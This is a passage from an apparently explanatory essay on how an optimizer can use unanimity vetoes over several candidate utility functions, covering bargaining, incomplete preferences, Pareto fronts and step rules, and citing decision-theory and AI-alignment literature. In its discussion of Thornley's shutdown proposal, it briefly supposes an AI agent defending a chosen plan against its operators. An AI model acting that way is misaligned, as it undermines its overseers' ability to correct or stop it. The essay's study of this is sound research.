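| Prior agreement to accept | (2, 6) | (6, 2) | (4, 4) |

The agreement doubles the expected utility whichever candidate is correct, so advance approval favors it over the stepwise vetoes. Approval of the final result would permit (2, 6) and (6, 2), since both are better than (0, 0), but it would also let the optimizer keep (3, 1) or (1, 3).

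In another example from Soares, Alice and Bob know that they will receive one of two offers, with equal probability. One brings Alice $1,000,000 and costs Bob $1, and the other does the reverse. If both must approve the final result, they will reject either offer, because one of them would lose $1. But both would approve a plan to accept whichever offer comes, because before they know which it is, each expects to gain almost $500,000.

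Philosophers disagree about whether to settle such cases by averaging. *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences* (Francis and Gustafsson, 2025) discusses a choice between gambles with the same structure. Suppose you can't rank a career as a lawyer against one as a poet, and an extra dollar of salary doesn't change that. One gamble makes you a lawyer on heads and a poet on tails. The other swaps the two careers and adds a dollar to your salary either way.

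The second gamble offers the same chances of better versions of the same careers, which seems a decisive reason to choose it. But however the coin lands, you will not prefer its result to what the first gamble would have given you. In *Decision theory for agents with incomplete preferences*, Bales, Cohen and Handfield defend a principle that therefore permits you not to prefer the second gamble. Francis and Gustafsson reply by looking at the reasons behind the preferences. Fulfillment favors the two gambles equally overall, while money favors the second, which pays an extra dollar, so nothing you care about favors the first.

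The same reply supports the agreement in the table, because each candidate's utility is higher on average. But the coin lands only once. If candidate 1 is correct and the optimizer receives (3, 1), the agreement lowers the true utility from 3 to 2 for a gain in a case that did not occur. Advance approval protects the correct utility on average, so it could allow a small chance of catastrophe for a large enough expected gain. A designer can prevent this by also requiring that every possible result pass final approval. The agreement in the table would pass both tests, but Soares's bet would fail by one dollar.

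### What an agreement needs

Judging the agreement in advance requires the probability p that the optimizer is offered (3, 1) first. Under the agreement, candidate 1 loses one unit with probability p and gains five otherwise, so it gains on average if p is below 5/6. Candidate 2 gains on average if p is above 1/6. At p = 0.9, candidate 1 would reject the agreement, but both candidates can gain on average if the agreement is randomized. If candidate 1 waives its veto with probability 1/2, it gains 0.05 on average and candidate 2 gains 2.15.

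If the designer mistakenly believes that the odds are even when p is 0.95, the full agreement lowers candidate 1's utility by 0.7 on average. Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge that their argument assumes shared beliefs about the offers. Members who disagree about the odds might find no terms that suit them both, although they could also gain from bets or insurance.

The economist Bewley developed a rule for a person who can't settle on one probability distribution. The person considers a set of distributions and leaves the status quo only if the alternative has a higher expected utility under every one. *Twofold Multiprior Preferences and Failures of Contingent Reasoning* (2020) illustrates the rule with a choice between a status-quo medical treatment and a new one. Suppose the current treatment cures 50% of patients, while the new one cures 40% according to one estimate the doctor considers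 and 70% according to another. A doctor who follows Bewley's rule keeps the current treatment. If the new treatment had been the status quo, the doctor would have kept that instead, because switching would cure fewer patients under the 70% estimate.

Bewley's rule is also a unanimity constraint, but it requires approval under every belief instead of every utility. A designer who is unsure about both the utilities and the odds could require approval under every combination of the two. In the coin example, the full agreement still passes if p could be anything from 0.2 to 0.8. If p could be anything from 0.1 to 0.9, it fails even with randomizing. At p = 0.9, candidate 1 approves only if its veto is waived at most 0.56 times as often as candidate 2's. At p = 0.1, candidate 2 approves only if candidate 1's veto is waived at least 1.8 times as often as its own. No terms satisfy both conditions,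 so the stepwise vetoes stay in force and every second offer fails.

The agreement also has to be enforceable. Once the optimizer has reached (3, 1), moving to (2, 6) would lower candidate 1's utility, so a new vote would block the move and break the agreement. People need contracts or reputations to prevent this. Soares expects capable agents to find some way to enforce such agreements, but grants that many existing systems pass up the gains. Enforcement is easier for candidate utilities because the designer can write the agreement into the acceptance rule. Wentworth and Lorell note that their committee is oddly inconsistent, since its members plan ahead when they sign the contract but ignore the future when they trade. They think this makes sense if a designer or a training process sets the trading rule beforehand.

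Finally, somebody has to decide how to divide the gains. With even odds, an agreement to always accept the second offer gives averages of (4, 4). If candidate 1 waives its veto a fifth of the time while candidate 2 always does, the averages are (4.4, 2). Reversing the roles gives (2, 4.4). All three agreements give each candidate at least the average of 2 it would get under stepwise vetoes, and other agreements give averages in between.

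Equal gains would select (4, 4) in the present units. But if we multiply candidate 1's utility by four, equal gains in the new units would give about (2.6, 4.3) in the old ones. Choosing a policy therefore raises the same bargaining problem as choosing a point did in the previous section. Soares accepts that the utilities alone can't solve it, and that the parties need more information, such as what each considers fair.

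### Incomplete preferences without wasted gains

An optimizer that has adopted the agreement behaves as if it had a single utility. Accepting both second offers maximizes the weighted average of u1 and u2 for any weight on u1 between 1/6 and 5/6. Wentworth and Lorell believe this happens generally. They argue that a committee can gain by filling in its missing preferences, at random if necessary, whenever it prefers one option to another and can't rank a third against either, as with pepperoni, mushroom and anchovy. They conclude that incomplete preferences are unstable, and that a committee that avoids waste will end up maximizing one utility function.

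Their target was a proposal by the philosopher Elliott Thornley, who hopes to use incomplete preferences to design AI agents that don't resist being shut down. Thornley (2023), in *There are no coherence theorems*, argues that an agent can avoid waste without completing its preferences. Suppose an agent with the committee's preferences has pepperoni and can swap it for anchovy, then swap the anchovy for mushroom. If it chooses arbitrarily whenever it has no preference, it might make both swaps and end with mushroom, even though it prefers pepperoni. Thornley proposes that the agent never choose an option worse than one it has already turned down. After giving up pepperoni for anchovy, it would then refuse the mushroom.

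If an agent has transitive preferences, knows what offers are coming and plans ahead, this policy never forces it to act against a preference. Suppose the agent gave up A and now has to choose between B and C. The policy rules out B because the agent prefers A to B, but the agent also prefers B to C. By transitivity, it prefers A to C, so both remaining options are worse than A. An agent that planned ahead would have kept A and never faced this choice.

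A committee with stepwise vetoes avoids that trap, because David and John would not both agree to swap pepperoni for anchovy. But it gets stuck in the opposite sequence, when it starts with mushroom and can reach pepperoni only through anchovy. *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (Petersen 2023) offers a rule that handles both sequences. The agent looks at all its available plans, discards any that is strictly worse than another, and picks any of the rest. If it reconsiders later, it still avoids the plans it discarded. Starting from mushroom, it discards the plan of staying there, because pepperoni is better. It can then choose anchovy or pepperoni without ranking them. Petersen proves that agents following this rule don't pursue dominated plans, even when chance is involved. The waste in the pizza example therefore comes from judging one swap at a time, and an agent can avoid it without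 completing its preferences.

However, Petersen's rule does not protect every utility from loss. An agent that goes from mushroom to anchovy lowers John's utility from 2 to 1, and the rule allows this because no available plan is better than anchovy for both people. A designer who wanted to keep the unanimity constraint would have to add final approval, which would leave pepperoni as the only acceptable result.

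In the comments on Petersen's article, Wentworth also objects that once the agent picks a plan, it acts as though its preferences were complete, so the rule merely completes them at the start. Petersen compares the agent to a mule that can't rank a bale of hay against a bucket of water. Once the mule starts walking, we can predict which one it will reach, but that doesn't mean it preferred that one when it set out.

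Unforeseen options can narrow an agent's later choices. Petersen proves a limit on this narrowing for cases without chance events. Suppose the options fall into groups, and the agent can rank any two options in the same group but cannot rank options from different groups. Then the agent can always choose arbitrarily among at least as many options as there are groups.

The dispute matters for Thornley's proposal because an agent that has settled on a plan might defend it against its operators. Neither account fully determines where an optimizer with several candidate utilities ends up. Petersen's rule, for example, can leave many plans that no other plan improves on, and the optimizer then chooses among them arbitrarily.

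## Is unanimity a hidden value choice?

A designer may adopt the unanimity constraint to avoid taking sides between candidate utilities. A critic can reply that the designer takes sides anyway:

1. The candidates disagree about which point on the Pareto front is best.
2. The optimizer nevertheless ends at a single point.
3. Which point it reaches depends on the start, the step rule, the units and the order of proposals, and the candidates do not jointly endorse any setting of these.
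4. Therefore, whoever chose the settings has ranked the outcomes without saying so.

The disagreement follows from the definition of the front. If two Pareto-optimal points differ in utility for any candidate, each must be better for some candidate, since otherwise one would be a Pareto improvement on the other. Away from the front, the candidates may agree. In the income-prediction test by Hu and colleagues, DualProj beat three other step rules on every measure, so preferring its result did not require favoring one objective over another.

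The optimizer also has to end somewhere, so staying put is a choice too. Rae (1975), in *The Limits of Consensual Decision*, quotes the political scientists Robert Dahl and Charles Lindblom: "government inaction is as much a choice of policy as government action". In the two-target example, an optimizer that stays at (2, 6) keeps the losses at 40 and 100.

Starting from (2, 6), candidates 1 and 2 rank the four step rules in opposite orders. Candidate 1 does best under the minimum-norm rule and candidate 2 under DualProj. A vote on the rule would therefore deadlock, just as a vote on the endpoint would.

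The conclusion is only partly right. Any stopping point at distance t along the segment minimizes the weighted sum (1 − t/10) f1 + (t/10) f2, so each endpoint implies an exchange rate between the candidates. One unit of candidate 1's loss counts as much as four units of candidate 2's at the minimum-norm rule's endpoint (t = 2), and as much as 1.24 units at DualProj's endpoint (t = 4.47). A designer who picks the minimum-norm rule therefore gets the same outcome as someone who openly gives candidate 1 four times candidate 2's weight.

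But these weights describe one run and change with the starting point. The whole segment is reachable from (2, 12), (5, 12) and (8, 12), and the minimum-norm rule moves straight down from them to t = 2, 5 and 8 respectively. A ranking of outcomes is consistent with all three results only if it treats those endpoints as equally good, and the same argument applies to every other point on the segment. So the designer has let the start's horizontal position determine the outcome without ranking the outcomes, and that position still determines how much each candidate gains.

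### Safety and neutrality

Requiring every listed candidate to approve each step guarantees safety, meaning that no candidate ends below its starting value. A designer can easily mistake that guarantee for neutrality, which would mean that the rule favors no candidate.

Munger and Vanberg (2021), in *Contractarianism, constitutionalism, and the status quo*, distinguish two complaints about unanimity in politics. One is that it treats alternatives unequally, because the status quo needs less support to survive than any alternative needs to replace it. The other is that it treats people unequally, because those who like the status quo can block everyone else.

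A rule that protects every candidate utility from loss cannot treat all outcomes equally. Candidate 1 ranks (2, 6) above (7, 3), and candidate 2 ranks them the other way. Moving from either point to the other makes one candidate worse off, so the rule must refuse both moves. It therefore favors whichever of the two points the optimizer starts from.

Supermajority rules also favor the status quo. Munger and Vanberg describe five voters who need a two-thirds majority to replace it. The status quo stays if three want the change and two do not, and it still stays if all five reverse their preferences. They also cite Kenneth May's theorem that, for two alternatives, simple majority rule is the only method that treats the alternatives equally, treats the voters equally and lets one extra vote break a tie. A designer who used majority rule among the candidate utilities would treat the status quo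 and the proposed move equally but lose the safety of the veto.

The four step rules treat the candidates alike in the sense that a mirror-image start gives a mirror-image endpoint. But each run has only one start, and from (2, 6) the vetoes protect candidate 1 more than candidate 2.

### Consent as a defense

Buchanan and Tullock defend unanimity on the basis of consent. In *The Rule of Unanimity*, another chapter of *The Calculus of Consent* on Econlib, they argue that any weaker rule lets some people harm others who did not agree. For example, the many owners of an oil field would all gain from a joint limit on drilling. But if a majority sets the quotas, it may give an owner with unusually modern equipment a quota that suits the others better. Only a veto protects that owner from every such loss. They conclude that a rational person would always support unanimity if reaching agreement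 took no time or effort.

They also use agreement to test whether a change is an improvement. If smoke from a factory does more damage than it would cost to prevent, the residents can pay for equipment to prevent it, and both sides gain. If no payment can get everyone to agree, even when bargaining is free, they deny that there was a real cost to remove.

According to Munger and Vanberg, Buchanan insisted that people actually pay the compensation and agree, partly because no outside expert can know their preferences. He also challenged critics to justify any other standard, asking "who are you and I to impose our private values"? Munger and Vanberg think critics of the status quo still need to answer that question.

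This defense carries over to an optimizer when the candidates stand for people, such as groups of users with different values, but it is much weaker when they are rival hypotheses about one correct utility. A hypothesis cannot consent, and nobody is wronged when a mistaken one scores badly. The designer can also calculate each candidate's utility without asking anyone. Vetoes for rival hypotheses are therefore a precaution, and the designer must weigh the harm they prevent against the gains they block.

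Buchanan and Tullock accept rules weaker than unanimity for some decisions. Bargaining takes time and effort, and people who do not know which side of future disputes they will be on may all agree to a weaker rule. Similar reasoning can settle a choice between step rules. Suppose the optimizer is equally likely to start at (2, 6) or (8, 6). Each candidate's average final loss is then 34.0 under the minimum-norm rule, 28.4 under Nash, 26.4 under UPGrad and 25.3 under DualProj. DualProj is therefore best for both candidates in advance, although their losses would rank the rules differently once the start was known. If the optimizer starts at (2, 6) more than about 68% of the time, candidate 1 has a lower average loss under the minimum-norm rule than under DualProj, so DualProj is no longer best for both.

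### What the starting state can reveal

The status quo may also deserve some protection because people have shaped it. In *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World*, Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2019) imagine that Alice sends a household robot to a purple door and forgets to mention a vase in its path. Because Alice has been moving around the room for some time and the vase is still intact, the robot can infer that she probably took care not to break it.

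The algorithm looks for the reward function that makes the present state most likely. For each reward function, it considers all the ways a person roughly following that function could have acted, and adds up the probabilities of those that lead to the observed state. Suppose Alice has passed the vase ten times, and each time it would survive with probability 0.95 if she cared about it and 0.5 if she did not. An intact vase is then about 600 times as likely if she cares. If her route never went near the vase, the vase would be intact either way, and the robot would learn nothing about whether she cares.

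Shah and colleagues compared this algorithm with several others in small simulated rooms, including one that penalizes any departure from the starting state:

| Test | Penalize any change | Infer preferences from the state |
|---|---|---|
| Avoid a vase on the way to a door | Succeeds | Succeeds |
| Avoid a moving toy train | Fails | Succeeds |
| Work out that Alice wants apples picked | Fails | Succeeds |
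| Use up a battery to keep the train running | Fails | Succeeds |
| Avoid a vase that was far from Alice's route | Succeeds | Fails |

In the battery test, the robot's stated task was only to reach a door. The train was running and one battery was already gone, so the algorithm inferred that Alice was willing to use batteries to power the train. The penalty on change discouraged the robot from touching the remaining battery. In the moving-train test, the same penalty led the robot to break the train so it would stay where it was.

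These results support learning from the status quo more than preserving it. A designer could use the starting state as evidence about which candidate utilities to list. But if one candidate only counted unused batteries, a unanimity constraint would fail the battery test, just as the penalty did.

The evidence is also incomplete. Shah and colleagues point out that the algorithm would not infer that people want oxygen in the atmosphere, because human action did not put it there. Their tests also assumed that the robot knew exactly how its surroundings worked and which features to consider. *Learning What To Do by Simulating the Past* (Lindner, Shah and colleagues, 2021) relaxed these assumptions by training models to represent the features and simulate the past. Given a single state, its algorithm could reproduce a specific skill in a physics simulation.

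This defense therefore depends on where the starting point came from. A power grid that engineers have adjusted for decades contains a lot of information about what people want, but the random initial parameters of a neural network contain none. Starting a run from random parameters is no reason to favor the endpoints it can reach.

### Who benefits from the status quo

Rae objects that a veto also protects advantages that nobody would defend. Under unanimity, Rae writes, someone could keep a twenty-seventh fur coat while another person's sick child goes unfed. Rae cites earlier critics of unanimity, including Brian Barry in *Political Argument* (1965). Some libertarians object too. Murray Rothbard, in a passage quoted in the Mises Institute's *Friday Philosophy*, calls the unanimity rule a fallacious support for the status quo.

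Buchanan and Tullock's smoky factory illustrates the problem. Suppose the smoke does 100 units of damage and the equipment to stop it costs 60. If the factory starts with the right to pollute, the residents have to pay it between 60 and 100 to stop. If the residents start with a right to clean air, the factory would offer at most 60 for permission to smoke, and they would refuse. The air ends up clean in both cases, but in the first the residents pay for it.

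The amount of smoke can also depend on who starts with the right. Glick and Lozada (2021), in *The Erroneous Foundations of Law and Economics*, point out that each payment leaves the residents poorer. People with less money usually buy less of most things, including clean air, so the bargaining can end with dirtier air than if the residents had started with the right.

Glick and Lozada also give a more extreme example. A society in which one person enslaves another may be on the Pareto front, because freeing the slave would make the owner worse off. A society in which both people are free may also be on the front, and the Pareto criterion cannot rank the two. Amartya Sen wrote in *Collective Choice and Social Welfare* (1970) that a society can be Pareto optimal and still be "perfectly disgusting".

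One reply is that Buchanan started from the status quo without endorsing it. A contributor to Liberty Fund's *Liberty Matters* (2013) reads Buchanan as giving it no moral weight at all. Even if that reading is right, requiring unanimity still gives the owner in Glick and Lozada's example a veto.

The fallback does not have to be the status quo. Rae notes that the economist Knut Wicksell wanted to require unanimity to continue public spending as well as to increase it. A single objector could then end an existing program, which no one could do alone if current spending were the default. Similarly, a designer could make an optimizer shut down or return to a known safe state whenever the candidates disagree. Each candidate would keep its veto, but the veto would protect that fallback instead of the status quo.

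The objection matters most when the starting point is good for one candidate utility and bad for another. If the starting point is bad for all of them, the floors may exclude nothing, as at (2, 12).

### When the search defines the front

Calabresi (1991), in *The Pointlessness of Pareto*, goes further and argues that every society is already on its Pareto front or about to reach it. If people knew of a change that nobody opposed and were able to make it, they would already have done so. Ignorance and the cost of reaching agreement limit what is possible, just as technology does. Reducing either one moves the front outward, which Calabresi sees as no different from inventing a better engine. On this view, nobody can use the Pareto criterion to criticize existing arrangements.

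This claim is too strong for the two-target example. An optimizer that proposes only the average gradient halts at (4, 2), although (4, 0) is better under both candidate utilities. Calabresi could say that (4, 2) is optimal for an optimizer with such a limited search. But the designer has both utilities and can easily find the better point, so halting at (4, 2) is clearly a mistake.

Calabresi's view is closer to the truth for a neural network with billions of parameters. There may be no way to know whether a point exists that every candidate would prefer, so in practice the front consists of the best points the search can find. The endpoint then depends partly on the step length, the kinds of proposals and the computing budget, as well as the starting point and the step rule.

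### Choosing which candidates to list

Calabresi also considers changes that would make nobody poorer but that somebody opposes out of envy or on moral grounds. If we discount such an objection because we think it does not deserve a veto, Calabresi writes, "we have introduced a nonunanimously held value".

A designer makes a value choice when drawing up the list of candidates, because the evidence alone can't settle which utilities to include. Until the video-game character in the earlier example meets a pit, a reward for falling into one fits the evidence too, and the designer has to exclude it as perverse for the optimizer to make progress. The choice is especially important under unanimity because each candidate gets either a full veto or no influence. If the designer lists every utility with at least a 1% chance of being correct, raising one utility's estimated chance from 0.9% to 1.1%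 can stop the optimizer.

Outsiders may also try to influence the list. Rae quotes Alexander Hamilton's warning that a foreign ally who wanted a war to continue could use bribes to block a peace treaty. A veto makes this easier because the ally needs to bribe only one person. If interest groups can nominate candidate utilities, one extreme nomination can likewise block almost every move.

Listing a candidate twice adds no new veto, but it can change where the optimizer stops. With two copies of candidate 1 in the two-target example, the average of the three gradients points from (2, 6) toward (3.33, 0) instead of (5, 0). DualProj then ends at about t = 3.25 instead of 4.47. The minimum-norm rule still ends at t = 2, because a copy does not change the convex hull of the gradients. Near-copies have a similar effect on DualProj, so its endpoint depends on how finely the designer divides the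 hypotheses.

### Remedies and the judgments they leave

A designer could choose the step rule at random so that nobody controls the endpoint. Starting from (2, 6), choosing each of the four rules with equal probability gives average losses of 12.2 and 44.9. Stopping at the average of the four endpoints, t = 3.36, would give lower losses for both candidates, 11.3 and 44.1. The lottery does worse here because the losses are strictly convex.

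The designer also has to choose the probabilities. Even a uniform draw from the reachable range requires choosing which quantity is uniform. If t is uniform between 0 and 6.32, half the draws fall below t = 3.16. If candidate 1's loss is uniform between 0 and 40, half fall below t = 4.47. Moving to a randomized start may also lower some candidate's utility. The designer can run the search in simulation and check the result against the real start, but then has to decide what to do when the result fails the check.

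Another option is to state axioms and use the rule that follows from them. Under Nash's axioms, the result doesn't depend on the units of the utilities, and under Kalai's, it doesn't depend on how the bargaining is divided into stages, but under the usual conditions no rule can have both properties. The designer has to decide which property matters more and choose a fallback. Kalai's solution also requires choosing an exchange rate between the utilities. The advantage of this approach is that people can debate the axioms before they know which candidate will benefit.

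The optimizer can also stop and ask a person. In Shah and colleagues' work, the preferences a robot infers from the existing state often conflict with the task Alice has given it. In their experiments, they added the two rewards using a tuned weight, but they suggest that a robot could instead tell Alice about the conflict and ask for more information. If the person has the authority to decide, asking is the most direct answer to the charge that unanimity is a hidden value choice. It also fits Buchanan's view that people reveal their preferences by choosing.

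The timing of the question matters. If the optimizer asks at (2, 6), the person can choose any endpoint from t = 0 to 6.32 without leaving either candidate worse off than at the start. If it first moves to (2, 0) and then asks, choosing t = 6 means overriding candidate 1's veto, because that candidate's loss would rise from 4 to 36. That is still below the original 40, but the person may not realize this unless the question includes that figure. Someone also has to decide whom to ask, which options to show them and what the system should do while it waits.

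Finally, the designer can write down a preference function and find the point on the front that suits it best. Tang and Lu (2026), in *ParetoM³*, present a current method for doing this. It minimizes a function f0, which the user supplies, over the weakly Pareto-optimal points. To recognize those points it uses a measure u(x), the largest improvement that some other point y offers to every objective at once:

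u(x) = the maximum over y of the smallest fi(x) − fi(y).

The value of u is zero exactly when x is weakly Pareto optimal. At (2, 6) it is 36, because moving to (2, 0) lowers both losses by 36 and no other point lowers both by more. At (4, 2), where the average-gradient optimizer stops, it is 4. Unlike γ, the length of the shortest vector in the hull, u also detects improvements that require a large jump.

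ParetoM³ minimizes f0 + ρu, where ρ is a large penalty. Each iteration improves the current point x, moves a second point y in search of a point that is better for every objective, then shifts weight toward the objectives that would improve least in moving from x to y. Tang and Lu prove that the method gets close to a weakly Pareto-optimal point if ρ is large enough, even when the objectives are not convex. They assume that wherever a weighted sum of the objectives is nearly flat, it is close to its minimum. This rules out poor local minima of those sums, which is a strong assumption for a neural network.

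In the experiments, the user gives each loss a priority r, and f0 measures how far the products r1 f1, r2 f2 and so on are from being equal. In the two-target example, the preferred point is t = 5 with equal priorities and t = 3.33 with priorities of 4 and 1. These priorities are a value judgment, but they are explicit numbers that anyone can inspect and dispute. They also depend on the units of the losses. Multiplying candidate 1's loss by four while keeping the priorities equal also moves the preferred point to 3.33.

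The method alone can leave a candidate worse off than at the start. From (2, 1), moving to t = 5 would raise candidate 1's loss from 5 to 25. The designer can prevent this by restricting the search to points at least as good as the start for every candidate. With convex losses, those points form a convex set, as Tang and Lu's theory requires. With equal priorities, the best point from (2, 1) is then t = 2.24.

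Specifying a preference does not guarantee that the optimizer will satisfy it. Tang and Lu compared five methods on a nonconvex problem with two losses, giving them the same random start for each of five preferences. Only ParetoM³ consistently reached the preferred value. Ye and Liu's navigation method got stuck elsewhere from one of the starts. On two sets of math problems with a small language model, ParetoM³ averaged 48.3% accuracy, compared with 46.9% for a fixed weighted sum. Tang and Lu have not yet tested it on larger models.

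### Measuring how much the choice matters

The choice of endpoint matters little when the reachable range is narrow or the candidates barely differ across it. A designer can check this by running the optimizer with every start and step rule that seems equally acceptable, and comparing the results. The runs should also vary the units and how the optimizer measures step length.

The designer should first discard any result that another result beats on every candidate utility, because such differences reflect the quality of the search. In the income-prediction test, this leaves only DualProj's result, so the four rules present no value choice. In He and Maghsudi's test on LLaMA-2, all three methods remain because their order for harmlessness is the reverse of their order for length, so the designer has to choose among them.

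For each candidate, the spread is then

(highest final utility − lowest final utility) / (reference difference).

The reference is the utility difference between two outcomes that the designer fixes in advance, such as a day of normal service and a day-long blackout. Dividing by it cancels both the unit and the zero point. In the two-target example, the two targets can serve as the reference outcomes, and they differ by 100 units for each candidate. These are the spreads over the four step rules in their original units:

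| Start | Reachable range of t | Spread for candidate 1 | Spread for candidate 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 1) | 1.94 to 2.24 | 1% | 4% |
| (2, 6) | 0 to 6.32 | 16% | 33% |
| (2, 12) | 0 to 10 | 20% | 37% |
| (2, 6) and (8, 6) together | 0 to 6.32 and 3.68 to 10 | 60% | 60% |
| (5, 6) | 2.19 to 7.81 | 0% | 0% |

From (2, 1), a designer could reasonably pick any of the four rules. The same would be true if the targets were only 1 unit apart. The losses on the segment would then lie between 0 and 1, so the choice of endpoint could change the losses by at most 1% on the same scale.

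The spread alone can be misleading. From the start (5, 6), all four rules lead to t = 5, but the vetoes would allow any endpoint from 2.19 to 7.81, and a Nash rule with unequal budgets could reach many of them. The designer should therefore report the reachable range alongside the spread, or an estimate of that range if it is too hard to compute exactly.
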